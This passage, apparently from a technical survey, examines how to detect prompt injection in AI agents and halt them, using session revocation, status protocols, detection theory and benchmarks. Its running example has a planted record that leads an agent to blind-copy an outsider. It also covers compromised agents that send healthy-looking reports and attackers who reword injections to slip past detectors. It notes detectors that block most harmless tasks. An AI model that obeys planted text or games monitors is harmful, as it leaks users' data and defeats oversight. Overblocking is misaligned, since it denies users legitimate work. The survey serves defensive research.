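*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July 2026 draft, adds rules that help products from different vendors work together. Each token must contain exactly one event and have a signature of a specified type. If the receiver doesn't choose a delivery method, it has to poll. With polling, the receiver doesn't need an address that can be reached from outside, but each event waits until the next poll. If the mail server polled every ten seconds, the average wait would be five seconds.

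*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the event. Its abstract covers "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of the event. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Who issued the token | The company's identity provider |
| jti | Unique identifier of the token | A random string |
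| iat | When the issuer created the token | A time in seconds since 1 January 1970 |
| aud | Intended receiver | The mail server |
| txn | Identifier for the transaction | The detector's incident number |
| sub_id | Whose session has ended | The agent's session and the company's account |
| events | Type of event | session-revoked |
| event_timestamp | When the revocation took effect | A time in seconds, as above |
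| initiating_entity | "admin", "user", "policy" or "system" | "policy" |
| reason_admin | Explanation for the logs | "Suspected prompt injection: unrequested bcc recipient" |
| reason_user | Explanation for the user | "We stopped the assistant because of a suspicious recipient" |

The last four fields sit inside the event and are optional in CAEP, although the interoperability draft makes "reason_admin" compulsory.

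The subject field determines how much the event shuts down. If it contains only the user's email address, the event covers all of that user's sessions, including those that don't involve an agent. Identifying the agent's session is more precise, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues only require products to support two kinds of identifier, an email address and an issuer's name for an account. A company could give the agent its own account and identify it by the issuer's name for that account. But if 200 employees share the agent, one planted record could cut them all off.

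A session-revoked event also reports something that has already happened, since its timestamp must be the time of the revocation. It doesn't require any particular response from the receiver. When a detector's evidence is inconclusive, the risk-level-change event fits better. It gives the subject's risk as low, medium or high and leaves the response to each receiver. The mail server could, for example, refuse messages to outside recipients at medium risk and refuse everything at high risk.

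### Proposals and one working demonstration

The proposal with the most institutional support is a later revision of Kasselman and colleagues' draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) published in July. It allows any participant, including the agent, its tools and the model, to subscribe to these events. A recipient should respond by reducing access, for instance by ending local sessions and discarding cached tokens, and must enforce a revocation "without undue delay", which the draft doesn't define in seconds. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and in September a new document replaced the version by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), but the proposal is not yet a finished standard.

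If the compromised agent is the only subscriber, the halt depends on the agent's own software. Subscribing the tool server as well avoids this dependence, because the server can refuse the agent's requests whatever the agent does.

*Real-Time Risk Signals for AI Agent Authorization* (Gupta, 2026) adapts the framework to agents more fully. Gupta points out that CAEP has no event for an agent behaving strangely, so companies would have to define their own. In a hypothetical case, an invoice agent that normally reads 15 invoices a minute reads 847 in 12 seconds. The software running the agent sends a custom event, and a risk engine raises the agent's score from 0 to 45, which is enough to block its next read. The blocked attempt adds 20 points, and the engine then revokes the session.

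Gupta's timeline and code need to be reconciled before anyone copies them. The timeline revokes the session because a score of 65 exceeds a threshold of 60, but the code uses a threshold of 80. With that code, the agent would keep its session, although the policy would still block its reads.

*Securing the MCP, Part Two* (Graham, 2026) goes further with a working demonstration that uses two IBM products, Antenna and Verify. A clinician's agent asks for patient records through an MCP server, and the clinician has to approve each sensitive read. After the clinician refuses three times in a row, the MCP server sends a session-revoked event. Antenna signs and delivers the event, then calls Verify, the identity provider, to delete the sessions. This is the closest public example to the running case, but it has no injection detector. A detector's verdict could replace the three refusals without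 changes to the rest of the chain.

The demonstration also exposes two problems. First, Verify ends all of the clinician's sessions, including the one in the clinical record system. That may be reasonable after three refusals, but it would be a severe response to a detector's false alarm. Second, mistakes in an event can go unnoticed. Graham found that if a timestamp is in milliseconds instead of seconds, Antenna accepts the event and reports success, but never signs or delivers it. With that mistake, the MCP server would have reported to the user that the session was over while the agent still had access. Graham's event also contains a field named "initiatingEntity", but the standard CAEP name is "initiating_entity", so an event written strictly to the standard may not work with every product. Anyone relying on such a chain should trigger it deliberately and check that the agent's next request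 fails.

### The Agent Status Protocol

Revoking a session makes one service refuse an agent. In a system of many agents, the other agents also need to know to stop working with it. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) proposed a format for telling them in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* on 16 October 2026. The format is at version 0.1, and no standards body has reviewed it.

Each agent sends short reports to a status server, including a regular heartbeat to show that it is running. Dashboards and other software read the resulting status. An agent's governance status can be normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy-violation or under-review. When a detector flags a possible injection, it sends the server an event that moves the agent from normal to quarantined, with the reason "suspected-prompt-injection". The detector uses its own credential, and the server records the source of the change.

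An operator ranks above a detector, which ranks above the agent. An operator can therefore lift a quarantine that a detector imposed, but the agent can't lift it by reporting that all is well. Gosmar and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, in which the detector only places the agent under review and a coordinating agent decides whether to quarantine it. The coordinating agent may catch a false alarm, but any quarantine takes longer to impose.

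The ranking is necessary because a compromised agent can send correctly formatted heartbeats and false reports indefinitely. The reports may not even need to be false. In the running example, the agent would accurately report that it was online, healthy and working on a task while it sent the outsider a copy of the email.

Quarantine is a label that other software has to act on. For example, the component that assigns work can stop giving the agent tasks. The operator may also revoke the agent's "ingest credential", after which the status server rejects its reports and soon marks it as unreachable. That credential covers only status reports, so a quarantined agent that has lost it can still send email until someone revokes its access to the mail server. ASP doesn't specify how to do that.

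The protocol can also reveal that a detector has failed. Detectors send heartbeats too, and the status server marks a sender as unreachable after 2.5 missed intervals, or 25 seconds with a ten-second interval. Gosmar and colleagues suggest restricting the agents that an unreachable detector was watching until the detector is reachable again, which comes close to failing closed.

### The exposure window

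Sending a signal to another service takes time, and the agent can keep acting while the signal travels. The exposure window begins when the agent reads the planted text and ends when the receiver refuses its requests:

window = detection time + delivery time + time for the receiver to act

The number of tool calls that fit in the window is the window's length multiplied by the agent's rate of tool calls. The table is based on one call every two seconds and a detector that needs one second. Graham's times include both delivery and action.

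| Case | Detection | Delivery and action | Window | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast push | 1 s (assumed) | 2 s (assumed) | 3 s | 1 or 2 |
| Graham's test | 1 s (assumed) | About 30 s | About 31 s | About 15 |
| Longest time in Graham's diagram | 1 s (assumed) | 75 s | 76 s | 38 |
| No revocation; token expires in 20 minutes | 1 s (assumed) | 1,200 s (assumed) | 1,201 s | About 600 |

Sub-agents multiply these numbers. If the agent had four sub-agents working at the same pace, nearly 80 calls would fit into the window from Graham's test. Caching can also lengthen the window. Gupta suggests that services store an agent's session status for ten seconds to avoid constant lookups, but bypass the stored copy when a revocation arrives. A service without that exception could allow five more calls per agent.

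The slowest stage varies. In Graham's demonstration it is delivery and action, so more frequent polling might help. In Gupta's scenario, the session ends about five seconds after detection, but even instant delivery would not have protected the 847 invoices the agent had already read.

In the running example, the agent does the damage with a single call, which sends an email. At the assumed pace, it makes that call two seconds after reading the customer record, so even the three-second window is too long. To stop the email, the enforcement point has to hold the call until the detector returns a result, as Copilot Studio does for up to a second.

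Revocation is more useful when an attack needs many calls. Suppose the planted sentence made the agent email 500 customers and blind-copy the outsider each time. With one lookup and one email per customer, the agent would send about seven emails in the 31-second window, and revocation would prevent the rest.

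## Theory: what a detector cannot decide

Holding each tool call until a detector replies closes the exposure window, but it only helps if the reply is right. Better training can correct some of a detector's mistakes, but not those that occur because the detector's input lacks the deciding fact. With an injection, that fact is often who wrote a sentence or what the user had authorised.

### Two runs that look identical

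In the running example, the customer record contains a sentence asking for an outside address in blind copy. It could have got there in at least two ways:

- Run A: John Doe wants his bookkeeper to receive copies of his correspondence. A colleague of the user typed the request into the record, as company policy allows.
- Run B: an attacker typed the same sentence into a web form that feeds the record, and the address belongs to the attacker.

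Suppose the detector receives the user's messages, the record and the proposed tool call. All three match character for character in both runs, including the address. Blocking the email is a false alarm in run A, and allowing it is a miss in run B.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that no policy can avoid both errors. Their theorem is about an agent deciding whether to act, but the same arithmetic applies to a detector. The detector receives identical input in both runs, so it must allow the email with the same probability, p, in each. Its chance of a miss in run B is p and its chance of a false alarm in run A is 1 − p, so the two add up to 1. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same input will be wrong in one of the runs.

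The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper or improper depending on its context, including who sends the information, who receives it and under what authority. Stating any of these in a record doesn't make it true. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that even a perfect detector of untrusted text establishes only that the text is present, not whether the operation it requests is authorised.

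The theorem applies only if a deployment contains such a pair of runs, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every deployment does. They note that extra verification can tell the two runs apart. In this example, an edit log that the attacker can't forge would be enough, as would asking the user. They argue, without proving it, that ambiguous cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision, because each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

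### A minimum for the combined error

Harmless and hostile inputs usually differ somewhat, and the total variation distance measures by how much. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible inputs, between the probability that a harmless input falls in the set and the probability that a hostile one does. One such set is all records that mention a blind copy. The distance is 0 if every input the detector can see is as likely among harmless inputs as among hostile ones, and 1 if no input occurs in both groups.

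The inputs that a detector flags are themselves such a set. The probability that a hostile input falls in it is the detector's recall, and the probability that a harmless one does is its false-alarm rate. The gap between them therefore can't exceed the distance:

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ distance

Since the miss rate is 1 minus recall, it follows that:

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − distance

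This is a classical result in statistics. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies an equivalent form to any monitor, however capable, that reads a single record of an agent's activity. A detector can in principle achieve the minimum by flagging each input that is more probable among hostile inputs than among harmless ones.

The figures below are invented and cover only records containing a request to send a copy to an outside address. They show how often each wording occurs among harmless requests, an attacker's first attempts, and the attacker's reworded requests.

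| Wording | Harmless | Hostile, first attempts | Hostile, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command addressed to an AI | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Request without a reason | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Request with a business reason | 80% | 20% | 70% |

For a list like this, the distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two columns. For the first attempts, the gaps are 50, 10 and 60 percentage points, so the distance is 0.6. The best detector flags the first two wordings. It misses 20% of attacks and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless requests. These two rates add up to 40%, which is the minimum.

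After the rewording, the gaps are 0, 10 and 10 points, and the distance falls to 0.1. The same detector now misses 70% of attacks, while its false-alarm rate is unchanged. The two error rates add up to 90%, and no detector that sees only the wording could achieve a lower total.

A strict limit on false alarms makes this worse. If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of 1%, the bound caps recall at 11%. The best achievable recall in this example is only 1.5%, which a detector would reach by flagging one in twenty of the requests that give no reason. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a similar calculation for tools that look for AI-written essays. With a distance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, such a tool can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

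Attackers choose one of the two distributions, so they can shrink the distance by imitating the ordinary correspondence that determines what harmless requests look like. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines, from the user's side, what happens when a detector gives a real attack a low score and the software that receives the score treats it as strong evidence of safety.

However, the reworded sentence still has to persuade the agent, which may find a routine-looking request easier to ignore. The attacker also needs a particular action, so the outsider's address has to appear in the proposed tool call, however innocent the planted sentence is. The distance between harmless and hostile tool calls may therefore stay large even when the distance between harmless and hostile sentences is almost zero.

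### More context can enlarge the distance

The bound depends on what the detector sees, so it isn't a permanent limit on detection. Extra input may greatly increase the distance, and it can't reduce it because an ideal detector could ignore the extra input. In runs A and B, adding a trustworthy edit log would raise the distance from 0 to 1.

Context is especially useful when the harm comes from a combination of actions. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fetches a web page, reads a local file and sends the contents out. Each action looks valid alone, and the harm is visible only in the full sequence. A detector that examines one call at a time therefore has much less evidence than one that receives the history.

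Sometimes a detector lacks a comparison it needs. Xu studied whether monitors could tell that a reply had leaked another customer's data. Language models performed at chance when told to imagine how the system would have replied without that customer's data. They reached 90% balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed, when given an actual second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two replies.

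Real detectors can also fall far short of the bound, so a high error rate in a test doesn't show that the information was missing. In one of Xu's conditions, the distance was 1 and a 20-line program made no mistakes, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. Extra context made Anthropic's action classifier worse, whereas an ideal detector would have ignored anything misleading in it.

### Formal limits on filtering

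Several papers prove stronger-sounding results about filters, and their assumptions determine whether they apply to a detector that can block an agent.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long time to solve. A hostile prompt hides its instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The theorem has four main assumptions:

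- Time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.
- The filter runs much faster than the model it protects.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough that a disguised prompt can pass as one of them.
- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived.

The second assumption is realistic, since Copilot Studio gives a detector only one second. The last assumption is the main weakness, because the theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model but doesn't show that filtering fails for the models companies use.

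Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that inspect a model's output, including filters that run longer than the model. The result covers outputs whose harm is difficult to judge, and they note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. An unapproved address in a "bcc" field is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not apply to a rule against it, however well the attacker disguised the planted sentence.

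A second limit applies inside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) considers models that convert instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation. It uses the total variation distance to bound how accurately anything can tell from that representation whether text came from a trusted source. For single words, the representations of trusted and untrusted text clearly overlap, because "send" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. For words in context, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. The theorem excludes external policy engines, so it does not limit a fixed rule outside the agent. However, a detector that is a language model and reads the hostile text could have the same weakness.

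*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a program that rewrites prompts can't at once treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. The paper's introduction lists classifiers among the defences with this structure, but its statement of scope excludes classifiers that make a discrete decision, along with output filters and human review. The theorem therefore doesn't constrain a detector that only blocks, though it could constrain a tool that cleans a customer record before the agent reads it.

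Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce every possible string of text, a filter that makes no mistakes exists only if some algorithm can always decide whether a string breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, including one that forbids any program that would ever perform a harmful action. Every filter for such a policy makes infinitely many mistakes. The theorem doesn't show how often mistakes occur in practice, and it doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. Amer and colleagues also warn that an agent's susceptibility to injection is not enough to show that it meets the conditions for their proof.

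Their positive result is more useful for halting agents. A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly if the policy is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. It can wait until the program attempts an action, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. The hard part is then writing the list. For example, a monitor can perfectly enforce the fixed rule against blind copies to outside addresses, but the rule would block run A's email as well as run B's.

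### Relative security

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) develops this idea into a guarantee that doesn't depend on judging whether a sentence is an injection. It applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. Trusted software then carries out the plan, using the language model for steps such as summarising an email. The model may still follow a planted instruction and request an action that isn't in the plan.

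Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys untrusted content. The definition then works in two steps:

1. Find the leaks. Take two runs in which the attacker plants the same text but the user's private data differs. If the attacker receives something different in each run, the agent has leaked information about the data.
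2. Compare the agents. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, with the same memory and trusted inputs, could also have leaked the difference between those two sets of data. The attacker may plant different text for the reference agent.

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A planted instruction makes it send the calendar to someone who hasn't requested a meeting. Dongol's definition allows this, because that person could have obtained the calendar by requesting one. If the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent violates the definition, because no genuine meeting request would have revealed the code. The plan determines what the agent may disclose, so nobody has to write a separate policy for each task.

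The basic definition has a gap. If an agent is meant to tell people whether they have guessed a secret number correctly, an injection that reveals the whole number would pass, because for any two numbers, some guess would have told them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version without this gap, and the theorem below satisfies it.

### The fence theorem

In Dongol's simplest design, the monitor lets the agent call only the tools on a list, and never examines the content the agent reads. A fence is a rule that removes certain tools from the list as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted.

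For the running example, suppose a planner has fixed two steps: look up John Doe's record, then email him. With a fence around every tool an injection could call, the run goes as follows:

1. The agent asks to read the customer record, and the monitor allows it.
2. The monitor removes "Send email" and the other fenced tools from the list.
3. The model obeys the planted sentence and requests an email to the outsider.
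4. The monitor refuses, and the outsider receives nothing.
5. The plan reaches its own email to John Doe, and the monitor refuses that too.

Dongol proves that an agent with such a fence is relatively secure whatever its plan is and whatever text the attacker writes. The proof, which Dongol checked with the proof assistant Isabelle, has a simple core. If the monitor silently refuses every injected call, those calls change nothing that the attacker can see, so the real agent looks the same as the reference agent. The guarantee depends on these conditions:

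- The fence covers every tool that an injection could call, takes effect by the first untrusted read, and never gives the tools back.
- Each injection triggers a single tool call. An injection that runs a whole program could instead alter data that the plan later sends.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. It can't decide when to obey by looking at private data or at the monitor's replies.
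- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see refusals or the timing of the agent's actions.
- Tools return no information to the agent beyond whether the monitor allowed the call. Content arrives only through separate reads.
- The run eventually ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also not be able to go on obeying injections forever.

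Some of these conditions are demanding. The third, for example, excludes Claude Code's agent, which can change its approach after a refusal. More importantly, Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every tool call, because they have no fixed plan to compare with. Ordinary agents work this way, as does the original version of the running example. A company would have to redesign such an agent before claiming the guarantee.

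Relative security also concerns only leaks. If an injection made the agent delete John Doe's record without revealing anything, that would not be a failure under the definition. A fence that covered the deletion tool would still stop the call, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### What the agent gives up

A fence treats every untrusted read as an attack. It misses no injected call to a fenced tool but raises a false alarm on every harmless record, so it is still subject to the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. It makes false alarms less disruptive by withdrawing only some tools while the rest of the plan continues. An agent that only summarises emails loses nothing if it can't fetch web pages after reading them, but an agent that has to reply to emails can't do its job if the fence withdraws the tool for sending them.

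Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent works under the same monitor and loses the same tools. Dongol points out that a monitor satisfies relative security even if it refuses everything, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still complete its tasks.

Moving the fence to a later point is an unsafe compromise. If it takes effect only after the agent has read the record, an injection can make the agent send out private data it already holds. Dongol gives two better ways to restore the lost tools.

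The first is to start a fresh model session. In the running example, trusted software could copy the address from the record, clear everything the model had read, including the planted sentence, give back the "Send email" tool and then send the planned email. But if the attacker had replaced John Doe's address with their own, the email would go to the attacker. Dongol's definition would accept that outcome, because the reference agent would have used the same address.

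The second is for the user to approve the exact email. An injected email to the outsider would not match the approved one, so the monitor would block it. Approving one use of the "Send email" tool is not enough, because the injected call could use up the approval before the planned email does. Even exact approval can leak information through timing. If the injected email happens to match the approved one, it goes out slightly early, and an attacker who measures this learns that the two were the same.

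## Tests with fixed attacks: what detectors catch and miss

Most detectors try to tell hostile content from harmless content. Researchers usually start measuring how well they do this with fixed attacks, which are written without regard to the detector. Real attackers can revise an attack until it gets through, so these tests tend to overstate how well detectors work, and a poor result is more informative than a good one.

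Some researchers run the detector alone on labelled texts and report its recall and false-alarm rate. Others attach it to a working agent and report the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants (the attack success rate) and the share of harmless tasks the agent still completes. The attack success rate also depends on the agent, which may ignore an injection that the detector missed.

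### Small text classifiers

The detectors that need the least computing power are small language models trained to sort text into attacks and harmless material. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in a version with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the models that drive agents typically have billions. The detector gives each passage a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

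This kind of classifier learns which wording tends to appear in attacks. In the running example, it would read the customer record without the user's request, so it would flag the planted sentence only if the sentence sounded like an attack.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgentGuard*, used Prompt Guard 2 as a baseline when they tested their own detector for web agents. Its recall varied enormously with the source of the attacks:

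| Source of the attacks | Recall of Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|
| Generated web pages with an instruction inserted at random | 2.6% |
| Pop-up attacks reproduced on popular websites | 2.1% |
| VPI-Bench, a set of visual attacks on agents that operate a computer | 0% |
| EIA, a set of attacks that make web agents leak private data | 92.8% |

Part of the 2.6% may reflect different definitions of an attack. Chen and colleagues took the inserted instructions from a public collection of everyday requests. A classifier trained to detect attempts to override a system's rules could reasonably label an everyday request harmless, even though the request does not belong on the page.

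On the same generated pages, the original Prompt Guard caught 93.4% of the attacks, but its precision of 53.6% implies that it also flagged 405 of the 500 harmless pages, or 81%. That many false alarms would make it unusable on these pages. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only six of the harmless pages, but it caught so few attacks that an operator would find it nearly useless.

PIGuard, a classifier from another research group, has done better with agents. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as email and banking. Without a detector, each of the two types of attack succeeded 22% of the time. PIGuard reduced those rates to 6% and 8%, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell only from 73% to 71%.

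PIGuard did much worse on long documents. When a model summarised government reports, PIGuard cut the success rate of one type of attack only from 86% to 80%, and of another from 89% to 75%. Wang and colleagues argue that existing detectors generally become less effective as the text gets longer, which is a particular problem for agents that run for a long time.

### When test data differ from training data

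*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, published in May 2026, examines why a detector can do well on one set of texts and badly on another. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections. They then tested them on 149 further prompts from the same collections and on three sets from other sources:

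- 768 prompts that mix requests for harmful content with ordinary requests. This set tests for misuse by the user more than for injection.
- 678 prompts, half of them injections and half of them harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks.
- 3,986 prompts from a standard injection benchmark.

The table gives recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that developers often turn into classifiers. The word-frequency detector uses only the words and word pairs that occur in the prompt. LLM Guard is an open-source scanner that Akinrele and Gowda used without retraining.

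| Detector | Same sources as training | Harmful and ordinary requests | Injections and harmless look-alikes | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96% | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| DeBERTa | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| Word frequencies | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

RoBERTa's recall was two-thirds lower on the standard benchmark than on familiar prompts. LLM Guard ranked last in the first three columns and first in the fourth. The first column is based on only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% limit allows two false alarms.

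The sample used to train a detector also mattered. Akinrele and Gowda trained each detector three times on different samples from the same collections. On the look-alike set, DeBERTa's recall averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so an operator who trained it on a slightly different sample could have ended up with a much better or much worse detector.

These recall figures also depend on knowing which threshold will produce a 5% false-alarm rate on the new data, but an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. Akinrele and Gowda therefore also set each threshold using familiar prompts and kept it for the other sets. RoBERTa's accuracy, the share of all prompts it classified correctly, fell from 96% on familiar prompts to 75%, 67% and 68% on the three new sets, where guessing would have scored 50%.

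On the standard benchmark, RoBERTa still gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 84% of the time. Its scores were therefore informative, but the threshold that suited the old data worked poorly on this benchmark. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the scores were poorly calibrated, meaning that a given score didn't correspond to the same probability of attack on different data, though they didn't measure calibration directly. Operators can reduce this problem by setting the threshold on a labelled sample of their own traffic.

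### Harmless text that resembles instructions

The harmless look-alikes in that study come from NotInject, a test set of 339 prompts by PIGuard's developers. Each prompt contains words that often occur in attacks, such as "ignore" or "system". The set exposes detectors that react to these words regardless of what the prompt means.

When Akinrele and Gowda limited LLM Guard's false alarm rate on NotInject to 1%, it caught none of the 339 attacks they had paired with that dataset. At 5%, it caught one.

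They also tried to improve the word-frequency detector by adding hand-written flags for suspicious phrases, such as references to a system prompt. On NotInject, the flags cut its recall at a 5% false-alarm rate from 54% to 5%, because they responded to words that also appear in the harmless prompts. A security team that adds a rule after every incident could make the same mistake.

The plain word-frequency detector was the most accurate on this set, at 81%, but that result probably won't carry over to real traffic. The attacks and the harmless prompts come from different collections, so a detector can partly tell them apart by style. Akinrele and Gowda also attribute its lead to regularities in the dataset.

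False alarms do more damage when a detector runs inside an agent. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, Wang and colleagues found that PIGuard reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 99% to 8%. This part of the test included no attacks, so the detector's interventions caused the loss. PIGuard's developers had specifically tried to prevent such overreaction. Prompt Guard showed the reverse pattern, leaving WASP's harmless tasks alone but reducing completion on AgentDojo from 73% to 40%. Testing on only one of these benchmarks could have made either detector look safe to deploy.

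Some instructions in tool outputs are harmless. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes a tool output that tells the agent to confirm a change by entering a code sent to the user's inbox. The agent has to follow this instruction to finish the job. Dhouib and colleagues found that some models trained to resist injection stop at such a step and ask the user for the code, even when the user has told them to complete the task alone. A detector that flagged every instruction in a tool output would interrupt the same tasks. To avoid this, the detector needs access to the user's request.

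### Language models that read content alongside the task

AgentWatcher, the detector that Wang and colleagues built, compares the content with the user's task. It works in three steps:

1. Trace: when the agent proposes an action, a language model estimates which parts of the content influenced it. The estimate uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how strongly it draws on each earlier token.
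2. Cut: software finds the three short stretches with the most attention and keeps some text around each. With the default settings, at most 630 tokens remain, however long the original was.
3. Judge: a second language model, the monitor, receives these passages, the user's task, the proposed action and a written list of rules. It explains its reasoning and decides whether the passages contain an injection. If so, it quotes the suspicious text.

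The rules make the detector adjustable. One default rule exempts instructions that the agent needs for its task, which would cover the confirmation code. Wang and colleagues also suggest that if a user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, developers could exempt the instructions in it. That would prevent false alarms, but it would also exempt instructions from an attacker who had gained access to Alice's account.

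AgentWatcher reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 22% to 1% for one type of attack and to 0% for the other, while harmless task completion fell from 73% to 71%. On WASP, attack success fell from 31% to 2% with no drop in harmless task completion. On the government reports, attack success fell from 86% to 6% and from 89% to 0%. The AgentDojo results were similar with seven models driving the agent, though all were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

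Most of this protection seems to come from the monitor. When Wang and colleagues skipped the tracing and gave the monitor all the content, attacks on AgentDojo and the government reports succeeded just as often as with tracing. Tracing helped more when a model was completing code, where it reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3%.

AgentWatcher checks the content for injections, so it can flag one that the agent is ignoring. In one of the paper's examples, it flags content that includes a planted demand for a payment, even though the agent has only proposed looking up a date. An enforcement point could then halt the run early, but it could also halt an agent that was resisting the attack.

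AgentWatcher's main drawback is speed. A check takes 8.2 seconds on average on a single high-end graphics processor, whereas Copilot Studio gives an external detector one second to respond. Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as shell commands or access to credentials.

### Screen readers for web agents

WebAgentGuard, from Chen and colleagues, reads a screenshot of each web page along with the page's text and the user's instruction. It reasons in writing and then gives a yes-or-no verdict. The guard runs while the agent is working out its next action, and the software holds that action until the verdict arrives. The rule is then as follows:

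- If the guard approves the step, the software carries out the action.
- If the guard rejects the step and a person approves it, the software also carries out the action.
- If the guard rejects the step and nobody approves it, the task ends.

Every rejection by WebAgentGuard therefore halts the agent unless a person intervenes, so a single false alarm in an unattended run ends the task. When Claude Code's classifier rejects a call, it refuses only that call and lets the agent try something else.

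Chen and colleagues trained the guard on web pages generated by GPT-5, covering 164 topics and 230 design styles. They tested it on another 1,000 generated pages, half of them with injections. The larger version of the guard caught 98.4% of the injections and flagged none of the 500 harmless pages. GPT-4.1, without special training for the task, caught 49.8%. The guard's base model caught 6.4% before training.

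The training and test pages came from the same process, so attacks from other sources are a better test of the guard. It caught 87.6% of the attacks in VPI-Bench, 93.7% in EIA and 90.2% of the pop-up attacks. Only the pop-up test included harmless pages, and the guard flagged about 8% of them, judging by the published figures.

With a false-alarm rate of 8% per page, WebAgentGuard's rule would interrupt 57% of harmless ten-page tasks if errors on different pages were independent. Pages on the same site resemble each other, so errors probably cluster and the real share may be lower. On WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary web tasks, Chen and colleagues found only a slight fall in task completion. The fall was larger for shopping, where tasks take more steps. Task completion partly recovered when the user could confirm a flagged page once and the agent then carried on.

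WebAgentGuard performed better in tests with working agents than its recall suggests. In VPI-Bench's Amazon scenario, attacks on an agent driven by Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 96.5% of the time without a guard and never with the larger version of WebAgentGuard. One likely reason is that the agent takes several steps on a hostile page, so the guard has several chances to catch the attack.

The larger guard took 3.2 seconds per page and caused no delay, because the agents in the test took between 5.4 and 7.7 seconds to choose an action. An agent that took less than 3.2 seconds would have to wait for the guard. In two misses that Chen and colleagues examined, the guard's reasoning identified the injected instruction at first but later left it out, and the guard passed the page.

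### Action detectors

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a ready-made detector in which a language model gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that a proposed tool call doesn't match the user's goal. The check triggers if the confidence reaches the developer's threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample configuration. For example, if the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the detector should allow a weather lookup but not a bank transfer.

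OpenAI built its own test set of 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of which contain a mismatch. In the table, "AUC" is the chance that a randomly chosen mismatch scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. The next three columns give precision when the threshold is low enough to catch 80%, 90% or 95% of mismatches.

| Model | AUC | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 1% false alarms | Median time |
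|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 4.0 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.9998 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 5.9 s |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.9987 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 5.9 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.9990 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 1.7 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.9930 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 1.5 s |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 98.2% | 84.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 1.2 s |

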